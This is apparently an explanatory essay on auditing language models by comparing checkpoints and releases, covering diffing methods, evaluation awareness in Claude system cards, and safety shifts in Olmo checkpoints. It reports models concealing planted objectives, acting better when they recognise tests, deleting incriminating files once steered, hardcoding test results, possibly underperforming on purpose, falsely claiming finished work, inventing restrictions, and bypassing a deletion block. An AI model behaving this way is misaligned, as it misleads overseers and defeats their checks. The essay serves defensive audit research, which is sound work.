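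All these methods except the crosscoder need two models with the same architecture, and a developer's next release may have a different one. The standard crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, but Anthropic says it tends to match concepts that are only roughly similar, so a new concept is mistaken for an old one. This is the opposite error from shrinkage, and it is worse for an auditor, who will never look at the feature. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reduces this error by reserving one section of features for each model and a third for concepts they share.

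Anthropic's research fellows used this method to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen they found a feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the answers more nationalistic, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may play little part in the model's ordinary answers. The Qwen feature reappeared in all five repetitions and the Llama feature in four. The fellows had not yet tried the method on frontier models.

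### Comparing what the models predict

Auditors can also compare outputs, which takes much less computing and often doesn't require access to activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the old model and the new one, then reports the 100 tokens that appear on the most lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking scores "cake" slightly higher even in unrelated text, although "cake" remains so unlikely that it would almost never appear in an answer.

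They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the beliefs is that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The results depended on the choice of text. Words for colours appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, and the corresponding belief concerns answers in Spanish.

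That is a good result for such a simple method, but the scoring is generous. For example, the token "Math" counts as a hit for the belief that reward models rate answers higher when they reassure the user that math is hard. An auditor without the list of beliefs would learn only that something about math had changed, which is true of most new models. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step in an audit, and it seems well suited to that.

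Logit diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath of Goodfire proposed in 2025 and Anthropic has used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns the same difference into a way of making rare behaviour common. The auditor generates text from the logits

new + α(new − old)

where α sets how far to exaggerate the change. Because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, each token's probability becomes proportional to

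*p*_new × (*p*_new ÷ *p*_old)^α

Suppose a token has a probability of 1 percent in the new model and 0.1 percent in the old one, and the relative probabilities of all other tokens are the same in both. Its odds rise about tenfold with each unit of α, so its probability is about 9 percent at α = 1 and 51 percent at α = 2. An auditor who would need a hundred samples from the new model to see the behaviour once would need about eleven at α = 1 and two at α = 2.

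The method is weaker for behaviour that is still very unlikely. If the behaviour's probability rises from one in ten million to one in a million between the checkpoints, the auditor needs α = 4 to bring it to 1 percent, which also amplifies every other small difference between the models. Kocher and colleagues note that the text may become incoherent before the behaviour appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only counts changes in logits and never generates text from them.

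The simplest comparison uses only the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 prompts written by chatbot users. In one method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions into general claims such as "the new model gives harmful advice more often". In the other, they ran a separate language model with an SAE on all the answers and based the claims on features that were active at different rates in the two models' answers. They tested the claims on another 500 prompts.

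The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model's claims were easier to use. Google's preview of a new Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9 percent of answers, up from 0.7 percent, according to a direct count. The language model described this change as more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The SAE belonged to a third model that processed only the answers, so the study doesn't test SAEs or crosscoders on the activations of the models being compared. It suggests that auditors should first find out what they can learn from answers alone, then require a more demanding method to add to that.

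### Why the published tests are probably too easy

Most of the evidence for diffing comes from model organisms, and there is good reason to think these are easier to diff than ordinary models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a very simple method. They ran each organism and the model it was finetuned from on 10,000 random texts, averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, and looked at which words the average difference represented. They also added this difference to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking gave baking instructions when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

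They then gave these results to a language model acting as an investigator and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned.

| Investigator | Identified the general subject | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With 50 questions and no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

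The researchers present these strong diffing results mainly as a warning about model organisms. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking whatever the input. This appears to be a form of overfitting. When the team removed the average difference from three models, two got better at predicting ordinary text. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator on average no longer identified even the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

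Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing test with Diff Mining. It did better than average activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. This makes Diff Mining more promising, though the change between the checkpoints is still a single planted subject.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show more broadly how much an audit's result depends on how researchers made the organism. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, using either synthetic documents describing the behaviour or transcripts of an assistant showing it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in one of two ways, and the combinations give 56 models. An investigator agent questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and had ten guesses at its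 hidden behaviour.

Five of the tool setups read or changed the model's activations. On models made from synthetic documents, with the weaker training against confession, these setups raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models made from transcripts, success stayed at about 34 percent. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with the tools than without them. The best tool, which needed no access to activations, had another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue. It raised overall success from 35.5 to 58.0 percent.

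AuditBench doesn't measure diffing directly, because none of the five setups compares the target with the original Llama. But the diffing studies rely heavily on organisms trained on synthetic documents, which make up 20 of the 33 in the activation-difference study, and tools of this kind helped most on these models. A success rate on such organisms is therefore a poor estimate of how many real flaws a comparison would catch. The 91 percent in the table doesn't show that a difference audit would pass the 42 percent break-even point in the earlier invented example, because working out that a model has learned something about medicine counts as a success in the 91 percent figure.

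Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can have good evidence and fail to use it. One organism cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The agent saw SAE features for competitive programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. An auditor who gets a list of words or features from a diff must likewise work out what to investigate.

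### Choosing the reference model

The obvious references for auditing a new release are its base model, an earlier snapshot from the same post-training, and the previous release. Suppose a developer trained both releases from the same base model. Even if the comparison finds every difference, what the auditors learn about the new release depends on which reference they use.

| | Compared with the base model | Compared with its own snapshot before reinforcement learning | Compared with the previous release |
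|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw from pretraining | missed | missed | missed |
| Flaw from fine-tuning data that both releases used | found | missed | missed |
| Flaw from the new release's reinforcement learning | found | found | found |
| Safeguard that only the previous release had | missed | missed | found |

Comparing a model with its base model captures the most post-training changes, but the developer intended most of them. Minder and colleagues found features in Gemma's chat version for jokes, requests to summarise, and the length of answer the user wants, and an auditor has to sort through these to find anything worrying. In the activation-difference study, using the base model instead of the chat model as the reference did not significantly change the investigator's scores on five types of planted false facts. So the extra differences don't necessarily hide a flaw, although the traces in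 those model organisms were unusually strong.

Comparing a checkpoint with an earlier snapshot leaves less to examine and shows which stage introduced a change. But someone must have audited that snapshot, or the base model and every stage in between. A chain of small comparisons can also miss gradual changes. If a feature becomes 25 percent stronger in each of four stages, no single comparison shows a large change, but the feature ends up about 2.4 times as strong as it began (1.25⁴). Auditors who work in stages should also compare the first checkpoint directly with the last.

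Unlike any snapshot, the previous release has a record of public use. It is also the natural reference for finding a regression, such as the sycophancy that appeared in an update to GPT-4o, which Anthropic thinks a diff might have caught before release. It is the only one of the three that can reveal a lost safeguard, provided that auditors look for features that disappeared as well as new ones. The methods are less well tested for finding features that disappeared. Minder and colleagues, for example, concentrated on features specific to the chat model and left those specific to the base model largely unexplored.

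However, a record of use is evidence only about behaviour that users noticed. If the previous release had a hidden objective that it had never acted on, its record would be excellent, and its successor would look safe by comparison.

### When both models have the flaw

If the reference model has the same flaw as the model under audit, better diffing won't reveal it. A crosscoder will give the flaw a score of about 0.5, like the thousands of other features the models share. An SAE trained on the differences between the models won't learn the flaw, because it is absent from those differences. If both models give a harmful token a probability of 1 percent, *p*_new ÷ *p*_old is 1, and logit diff amplification leaves the token at 1 percent however high the auditor sets α.

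Anthropic's results probably include a real example. The fellows found the Communist Party feature in Qwen3-8B by comparing it with Llama, and a similar one in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by comparing that with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek built its model on a Qwen3 base, so an auditor would usually choose a Qwen model as the reference. That comparison would probably have classed the feature as shared. The feature stood out because GPT-OSS-20B came from a different developer in a different country.

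Comparing against an unrelated model is therefore a useful supplement when auditors suspect an inherited flaw. But it makes the other two premises harder to satisfy. The auditors have no particular reason to trust the unrelated model, and the difference is very large because it includes everything the two developers did differently from the start of pretraining. Unrelated models can also share flaws, because their developers collect much of the same web text and some train on answers from the same stronger models, as the Olmo team did.

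A difference audit supports only the claim that the new model is no worse than the reference in certain respects. To claim more, the safety case needs separate evidence about the reference. If that evidence doesn't already exist, the auditors have to examine the reference by itself.

### When training puts an old feature to new use

The audit is harder when the reference checkpoint already contains the parts of a flaw but they don't yet produce it. Post-training may make an existing feature active more often, or connect it to behaviour it didn't influence before. Neither change requires a new feature, and much of the evidence in earlier sections suggests that post-training often works this way.

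A feature might have the same direction in both models but be active on one token in 10,000 in the old model and one in 1,000 in the new one. Stage-wise diffing compares directions, so it would report no change. A crosscoder assigns each feature a single strength per token, shared by both models, so it can't easily describe a concept active in only one of them on a given token. It may create a second feature with the same direction and label it as new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one now active in different places.

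For this problem, a simple count works better than more elaborate methods. The auditor runs both models on the same text, applies the same SAE to both, and compares how often each feature is active. In 100,000 tokens, the feature in the example should be active about 10 times in the old model and 100 times in the new one, far more than chance would explain. OpenAI's researchers found their "misaligned persona" features in a similar way. They compared SAE activations before and after fine-tuning, then searched about 1,000 of the features that had changed most, which takes a lot of work.

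A change is even harder to detect when fine-tuning leaves a feature as it was but gives it a new connection. In the earlier invented example of backtracking, fine-tuning left the reading along the direction unchanged and only made later layers respond to it. The activations at that layer are therefore identical in both models, and no crosscoder or SAE trained there can find the change, which appears only in later layers. Most of the studies described above used activations from a single layer near the middle of the model, so an auditor who copies their setup could miss such changes completely.

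Steering both models with the same direction can reveal the new connection, as it did for backtracking. Kassem and colleagues did a version of this with the features their method marked as most specific to the fine-tuned models. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, an original model correctly answered no, but it answered yes after they added the baking feature from the fine-tuned version. Adding features for harmful advice also produced harmful advice in models that hadn't given any before. They conclude that for misalignment the capability was already present but inactive. If so, the features that looked newest existed before fine-tuning, which only changed how often they were active.

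That conclusion is plausible, but steering can't fully establish it. Adding a direction may introduce information that the model didn't already have, and a model steered strongly enough toward ovens at 450°F may mention them without having had any such tendency. For the model organism trained to express love for cats, steering the original model produced expressions of affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The original model therefore seems to have had a broader concept that training narrowed, so calling the final preference either new or inherited would be wrong.

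Tracking a prediction through the layers can at least show an auditor where to look. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) describes a way to do this without features. The method converts the model's state at each layer into a next-token prediction and measures how far that is from the model's final prediction. Across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, predictions settled at later layers in the instruction-tuned ones. An auditor who found this delay only for certain kinds of request could train a crosscoder on the late layers with text of that kind, instead of on the middle layer with general text.

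Comparing logits also covers every layer, since a new connection that affects behaviour must change the output. But the two models' logits will differ only on text that activates the feature. If a planted behaviour depends on a date in the prompt, as in the secure-code experiment, and none of the auditors' texts contains that date, the two models may make almost the same predictions.

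## Choosing snapshots during post-training to catch mechanisms that appear late

Auditors have to choose their snapshots as carefully as their methods. Comparing the base model with the finished one shows the combined effect of every post-training stage, but not which stage caused which change. If auditors stop at a snapshot from the middle of post-training, they miss everything that happens afterwards.

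### How an old feature can gain influence late

Post-training can connect a feature the base model already has to new behaviour, as it apparently did for backtracking, and reinforcement learning can strengthen connections that raise the score. For example, a base model might have a feature that is active on contrived stories. If post-training rewards good conduct in many contrived scenarios, it may connect that feature to good conduct. The model would then behave well in contrived scenarios, including most safety tests, for a reason that might not apply in ordinary use.

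### What grew during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a possible example. As training went on, the model stated more and more often that it was being tested, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. The tests might therefore have made it look safer than it was. Discarding the answers that mention a test would help only if the model always mentioned the tests it recognised, so the researchers examined its internals before release to check. They believe this was the first such audit of a frontier model.

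They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. Then they ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on the same text and calculated for each feature:

change = (mean strength in the final model) − (mean strength in the early snapshot)

They ranked the features by how much they had grown, averaged over all the tokens in a dataset. Four of the eight datasets contained scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as the "synthetic honeypots", where the model might find a chance to delete files that incriminate it. Four features suggested that the model was treating the scenarios as artificial, and each was among the ten that grew most on at least one of these datasets. A dash in the table means the feature was not in the top ten.

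| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The honeypot ranks are the best evidence in the table because the researchers measured those activations only on the prompts. On the other three datasets they included the model's answers, so a feature could have grown because the model talked more about being tested. The two control datasets are also useful, because features barely changed on random pretraining documents, and the large changes on ordinary chat questions mostly concerned conversation format.

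The same lists also contain features for colons in structured data, word fragments and business email. Averaging over tokens favours features that are active on almost every token and, as with reconstruction loss, can hide a feature that is rarely but strongly active. Auditors should also rank features by their largest change on any single token.

The researchers also had to recognise which of the listed features mattered. They replaced the automatic labels of all four with their own, and they already knew that the model was mentioning tests more often. Without that clue, another team might have ignored the feature labelled "machine-generated text" because the label seemed to fit machine-generated prompts. The SAE also came from one snapshot, so it might have had no feature for a concept that arose after that snapshot.

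The features that became weaker on the honeypots included one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and another for attempts to make the model play a misaligned AI. Anthropic takes this as a sign that alignment really improved. That is plausible, but the researchers tested the causal role of only those features connected with tests and fiction.

### What suppressing the features did

The researchers tested whether such features affected behaviour by suppressing 14 directions, one at a time, steering the model away from each at every token. Ten were SAE features: the four in the table and six others related to subjects such as fantasy, simulations and tests of fate. The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

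In 100 honeypot scenarios, the unmodified final model said it was being tested, or might be, more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1 to 5 percent of scenarios and at most in 8 to 9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11 percent without any suppression.

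The researchers also suppressed ten random features with the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests less than suppressing the chosen features did, and it produced no misbehaviour in 1,000 attempts (100 scenarios for each feature). It's therefore very unlikely that just any change of this size would have caused the misbehaviour. The control is less informative about the four directions from contrasting prompts, because the researchers didn't scale those to the same length.

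Anthropic stresses that even the most effective suppression left Sonnet 4.5 no worse than Sonnet 4. The honeypots are weak evidence of a difference between the suppressed Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, because the gap is only 2 to 3 percentage points and its sampling error, with 100 scenarios per model, is about 4. The evidence from the research sabotage scenarios is much stronger. Suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour there from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40 percent. Suppression caused no misbehaviour in the financial crimes scenarios.

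In one honeypot, an AI assistant at a company has been sharing the company's techniques with students and learns that a compliance scan is coming. The unmodified model refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal direction representing being tested, the model completed its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model can recognise a test without saying so, and that doing so affects its behaviour. But the modified model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion, so the intervention may instead have made it think less carefully.

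The researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and already misbehaved occasionally. Suppression reduced mentions of tests to zero for almost every direction and increased misbehaviour more than in the final model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. An auditor who had only this snapshot would have overestimated how much the released model's good conduct depended on recognising tests. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for part, but not all, of the improvement during training.

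The earlier snapshot was also useful because its answers mentioned tests less often. The researchers wanted to know whether natural variation in the four features predicted misbehaviour in answers that didn't mention being tested. The final model produced too few such answers, so they needed the earlier snapshot, from which they sampled 1,000. The features predicted misbehaviour better than chance but only weakly.

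Anthropic's researchers call their experiments "far from airtight". They chose the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled answers. The directions may combine recognising a test with acting ethically, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. The analysis found no growing features for deception or secrecy. The researchers suspect recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles, since the suppressed model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. They also think the ability to recognise tests may have been present near the start of post-training, and that training made it more prominent. If so, the mechanism became influential late rather than appearing late.

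### Whether the same thing happened in later Claude models

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some scenarios much like the honeypots. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports that the company left such scenarios out of the new model's training, along with other components it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then examined an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. Without written-out reasoning, the snapshot mentioned tests in 12.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 26.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, it did so in 17.1 percent, compared with 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

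Awareness rose again during the rest of training, and in Anthropic's own tests the final model mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. An auditor who relied on the early snapshot would have reported that the change had largely solved the problem. Anthropic can't fully explain the rise. It suspects training that taught the model to think about why a user might be asking something, since "to test me" is often a reasonable answer.

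Evidence from the model's internals was more mixed. The researchers compared several post-training checkpoints and inspected the ten features that grew most on each dataset. A feature for storytelling prose ranked second on both the blackmail scenarios and a set about framing someone for crimes, and eighth on research sabotage. Anthropic suggests that the model may have come to treat these scenarios as low-stakes stories, but considers the significance unclear. Suppressing evaluation awareness had a weaker effect than in Sonnet 4.5, and in the automated audits random directions produced some of the same effect. The experiments on the two models used different directions and tests, so their results are only roughly comparable.

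The researchers also tracked selected features on transcripts from the reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in the features for evaluation awareness or deception. Over the same training, however, the model mentioned tests more often during evaluations. The two results are compatible because they came from different texts. A mechanism that is active in safety tests may not show up in training transcripts about mathematics or code, so auditors should run the same safety scenarios through every snapshot they compare.

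Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes another such comparison, and this time the researchers found no particularly concerning pattern. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became stronger on honesty tests, and features for science-fiction AIs became weaker on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Both changes fit the behaviour the company wanted. A feature for spiritual content also became stronger on many tests, which is harder to explain.

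The model still appeared to recognise tests despite the lack of growth. Instead of training a new SAE for this question, the researchers used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on a blackmail test. They found very high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness in the unmodified model. After suppression, the model almost never mentioned a test, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. If a mechanism is already strong in the early snapshot, comparing that snapshot with the final model will show little change, which is the shared-flaw problem from the previous section. If suppression removes only part of the awareness, the resulting misbehaviour may understate how much the model would misbehave with no awareness at all.

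By July 2026 the method had changed. In the section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an investigator model translated activations into short descriptions and searched them for conflicts with Opus 5's stated reasoning. The section does not compare snapshots. In one task, Opus 5 double-counted a receipt while the descriptions suggested it was thinking about a lenient grader, although the prompt did not mention grading. In another, it worked around a block on deleting data, apparently acting as if the user had approved when the user had not.

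These findings are more specific than a ranking of features, but Anthropic notes that the activations came from an earlier snapshot, not the released model. Applying the findings to the released model assumes that the relevant mechanisms did not change in between. That assumption may not hold, since Opus 4.5's evaluation awareness changed considerably between the early snapshot and the final model. Translating activations from the final Opus 5 on the same tasks would test the assumption directly.

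### Cheating learned during reinforcement learning

Reward hacking is another reason to audit during reinforcement learning. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. A base model may have learned about such tricks from its training text, but only reinforcement learning rewards the model for using them.

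A model can keep some tendency to cheat even after it stops cheating in the obvious cases. On coding tasks that had often led earlier models to cheat, Anthropic's classifier found cheating in 14 percent of Opus 4.1's attempts and none of Opus 4.5's. On tasks that the researchers had made impossible to solve honestly, Opus 4.5 still cheated 55 percent of the time, and 35 percent when the prompt told it not to. An auditor who tested only the first set might conclude that the mechanism behind the cheating was gone.

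Anthropic also published a study in November 2025 on what it calls natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model that learns to cheat in training may generalise to other kinds of misconduct. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to present the cheating as acceptable in that environment. Anthropic has used it in a significant share of its coding environments since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

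Two snapshots could cheat equally often but differ in what else they learned from cheating, depending on how the training prompts described it, so auditors need to measure more than the rate of cheating. They should examine the first snapshot after cheating becomes common, read those prompts, and test for misconduct outside coding.

Auditors should also be careful with text from the training environments. In Opus 4.5, a feature for goal-directed AI and instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources) was very frequently active on an inoculation prompt that encouraged the model to maximise its score. The model could have been adopting a dangerous aim, or the feature may have been active because the prompt described one. Running the same task without the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

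### Safety can rise and fall between stages

The Claude snapshots are not public, but Olmo 3's are. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 12 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter version. They gave each checkpoint harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench and AILuminate test sets, sampled one response per request, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the final answer was unsafe.

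| Checkpoint (7B) | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

In both branches, the preference training between these two stages raised the rate of unsafe answers. The reinforcement learning that followed lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither finished model was as safe as Instruct after supervised fine-tuning. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers twice as often as that earlier checkpoint. An auditor who had approved the checkpoint assuming that later stages would only improve it would have been wrong. In the Olmo team's own tests, however, the 32-billion-weight Think model's safety score rose at every stage, so a pattern found at one size or on one test may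 not hold for another.

The Think model is less safe than Instruct at each matching stage, but Latif and colleagues caution against attributing this to reasoning training, because the two branches also differ in their training data and objectives. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they used Qwen3, which lets users switch written-out reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes, from 47.1 to 52.8 percent in the smallest model and from 18.3 to 20.0 percent in the largest, though the increase was statistically significant only in the three smaller models. Because the weights stayed the same, comparing checkpoints could not have revealed this effect, so auditors have to run each snapshot in both modes.

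Olmo's RL-Zero models are more useful for deciding when to audit. They all start from the same base model but are trained with different prompts and rewards in reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on instruction following gave unsafe answers 10.3 percent of the time, the one trained on code 25.7 percent, and the one trained on general chat 55.7 percent, which is a higher rate than the base model's. Planning to audit "after reinforcement learning" is therefore too vague, because a change of prompts or rewards within that stage may matter as much as the move from one stage to the next. These tests measure behaviour, so they show when something changed but not which mechanism was responsible.

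### Where to place the audits

Auditors can rarely afford a full audit of every snapshot, but saving the snapshots costs relatively little. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 gigabytes, so 64 checkpoints need about four terabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's internal state, which can take several times as much space as the weights. The following procedure puts most of the effort where change is likely:

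1. Before post-training starts, list every planned change of objective, reward or data. Save a checkpoint, with the optimiser's state, just before and just after each one.
2. Within long stages, also save checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Run a small, fixed set of measurements on every saved checkpoint. Include mentions of being tested, rates of cheating, and the strength of important features on the same safety scenarios.
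4. Carry out a full audit at the end of each objective or major block of data, and whenever one of these measurements changes sharply.
5. Audit the final checkpoint, however clean the earlier results were.
6. When an audit finds something, search backwards through the saved checkpoints for its onset.

Ordinary test scores can serve as a measurement in the third step. In the Opus 4.6 assessment, Anthropic looked for tasks on which a fairly poor result from an earlier snapshot still beat a fairly good one from a later snapshot. Such a drop could mean that the model had begun to underperform on purpose. Anthropic flagged eight of about 200 dangerous-capability tasks. It attributed three to later snapshots refusing more requests and three to other ordinary causes, such as nearly perfect scores with little room to vary. It had no clear explanation for the other two, but a brief investigation suggested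 a harmless cause. This check takes little extra work once the scores exist, but it would miss a model that underperformed at every snapshot.

The interval between full audits should depend on how fast the model is changing and how long an audit takes. Olmo 3.1's extended run completed 1,550 steps in 21 days, or about 74 a day. The UK institute's test of Opus 4.5 lasted eight days, in which time a model training at Olmo's pace would complete about 590 more steps. If the developer started an audit of that length every 500 steps, a mechanism that emerged just after one snapshot could go unreported for nearly 1,100 steps. Auditing more often would shorten the wait for the next snapshot but not the time the audit takes. If a developer's safety case for continuing the run assumes early detection, it has to account for both delays.

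Some developers train on all their environments at once, so there may be no obvious change of objective to audit. They can still log the proportion of each kind of task and treat a large shift as a change of data. When the learning rate varies, some steps change the weights far more than others, so it would be better to space snapshots by how much the model's predictions on a fixed text have changed than by the number of steps.

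### Searching backwards for the onset

Suppose that auditors find a mechanism in the last of 64 saved checkpoints and know that it was absent at the start of the run. Auditing the checkpoints in order could take 63 more audits. Halving the range each time takes only six, because 2⁶ = 64. If the mechanism first appeared at checkpoint 41, the search would go like this:

| Checkpoint audited | Result | Onset must lie in |
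|---|---|---|
| 32 | absent | 33–64 |
| 48 | present | 33–48 |
| 40 | absent | 41–48 |
| 44 | present | 41–44 |
| 42 | present | 41–42 |
| 41 | present | 41 |

For *n* checkpoints, auditors need log₂ *n* audits, rounded up, so a thousand checkpoints would need only ten. Each audit is much shorter than the original search because the auditors already know what they are looking for.

One wrong result makes the search end at the wrong checkpoint. If each audit is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. Repeating two audits, those of the last checkpoint where the mechanism seemed absent and the first where it seemed present, will catch a single mistake made anywhere in the search. For example, if the audit of checkpoint 48 misses the mechanism, every later audit will show it as present, and the search will end with an apparent onset at 49.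 Repeating the audits of 48 and 49 will expose the error, unless the repeated audit gives the same wrong result.

The method finds the first appearance only if the mechanism stays once it appears. Suppose it was present from checkpoint 10 to 19, disappeared, and returned at 50. The first audit, at checkpoint 32, finds nothing, so the search continues in the later half and ends at 50. The auditors would then examine the training data from that point and miss the earlier episode, which might better explain where the mechanism came from.

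Measurements from Olmo's Instruct branch show that a problem can disappear and then return during post-training. If auditors set the limit at 5 percent unsafe answers on AILuminate, the base model would exceed it, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning would fall just within it, and the finished model would exceed it again. A binary search between the base and finished models would fail because the problem is present at both ends, so auditors would have to start from the fine-tuned checkpoint. This kind of failure is less likely if they first audit the model at every change of objective, then use binary search only within a stage where the result changes.

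The Olmo team produced one of its fine-tuned checkpoints by averaging two runs. A backward search that reaches a merged checkpoint like this one has to continue along both runs. The mechanism may also be absent from both runs and appear only in the average.

Auditors have little reason to halve when a single measurement per checkpoint is enough. Measuring one known feature on 100 prompts takes so little compute that they can do it on all 64 checkpoints and plot the result. The plot would reveal a mechanism that comes and goes, or one that grows gradually with no real onset. Halving is more useful when each audit involves long agent tasks or suppression experiments.

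Finding when a mechanism first appears narrows the possible causes but doesn't establish one. If it appears between checkpoints 40 and 41, the developer can restart from 40 twice, once with the suspected data and once without, and see whether the mechanism appears in each run. Anthropic could use this method to test its explanation for the late rise in Opus 4.5's evaluation awareness, by leaving out the training that encouraged the model to think about a user's motives.

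### When an early finding disappears

The main argument against auditing throughout post-training is that much of what auditors find will be gone by release. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.5 and saw partly trained snapshots claim to have used tools that had failed, declare unfinished programming tasks complete, and invent restrictions on what they could do. One snapshot repeatedly wrote that the answer to a question was F and then submitted E, the answer the grader expected. Investigating every such incident in depth would take time away from auditing the final model, which matters more.

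As a hypothetical example, suppose auditors make ten findings in an early snapshot, each finding takes four days to investigate fully, and seven will disappear during later training. Investigating all ten immediately takes 40 days. If the auditors instead wait and recheck each finding in the next snapshot, at half a day each, the checks take five days and investigating the three remaining findings takes 12, for a total of 17 days.

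If the finding persists, waiting can mean repeating more of the training. A developer who catches a mechanism at checkpoint 44 and returns to checkpoint 40 has to repeat four intervals, while one who finds it only at checkpoint 64 has to repeat 24, more than a third of the run. Auditors should also not wait when the mechanism could cause harm during training, for example by helping the model escape its sandbox. If a finding raises doubts about the tests, as evaluation awareness does, they should investigate it at once, because all later results depend on those tests.

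A second check should also examine more than behaviour. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot misbehaved in a few honeypots and the final model in none, so the problem seemed to be gone, but suppressing evaluation awareness brought some of the misbehaviour back. Before treating an early finding as resolved, auditors should run the original scenarios on the later snapshot, measure the same features, and repeat any suppression that affected the earlier snapshot.

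## Auditing the deployed system and repeating the audit after updates

Auditors can also examine the finished model on its own. Its weights are the ones that will be deployed, so the bridging premise only has to cover what the developer adds around them or changes afterwards. The model contains any mechanisms left over from pretraining as well as those that post-training added. Auditors don't need a trusted earlier model for comparison, and a flaw shared with the previous release is no harder to find than a new one.

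Without an earlier checkpoint for comparison, auditors can't tell what has changed. Suppose they train an SAE with 32,768 features on the finished model and spend one minute checking each feature. That would take 546 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. With a trusted earlier checkpoint, they could start with the 300 features that changed most and check those in five hours. Behavioural testing has the same difficulty, because testers have to think of the situation in which the model would misbehave.

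### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues tested a direct audit under controlled conditions in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit those biases, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Four human teams investigated the model. Researchers can score the auditors in this exercise because they know the hidden objective, but people who have learned it can't take part again.

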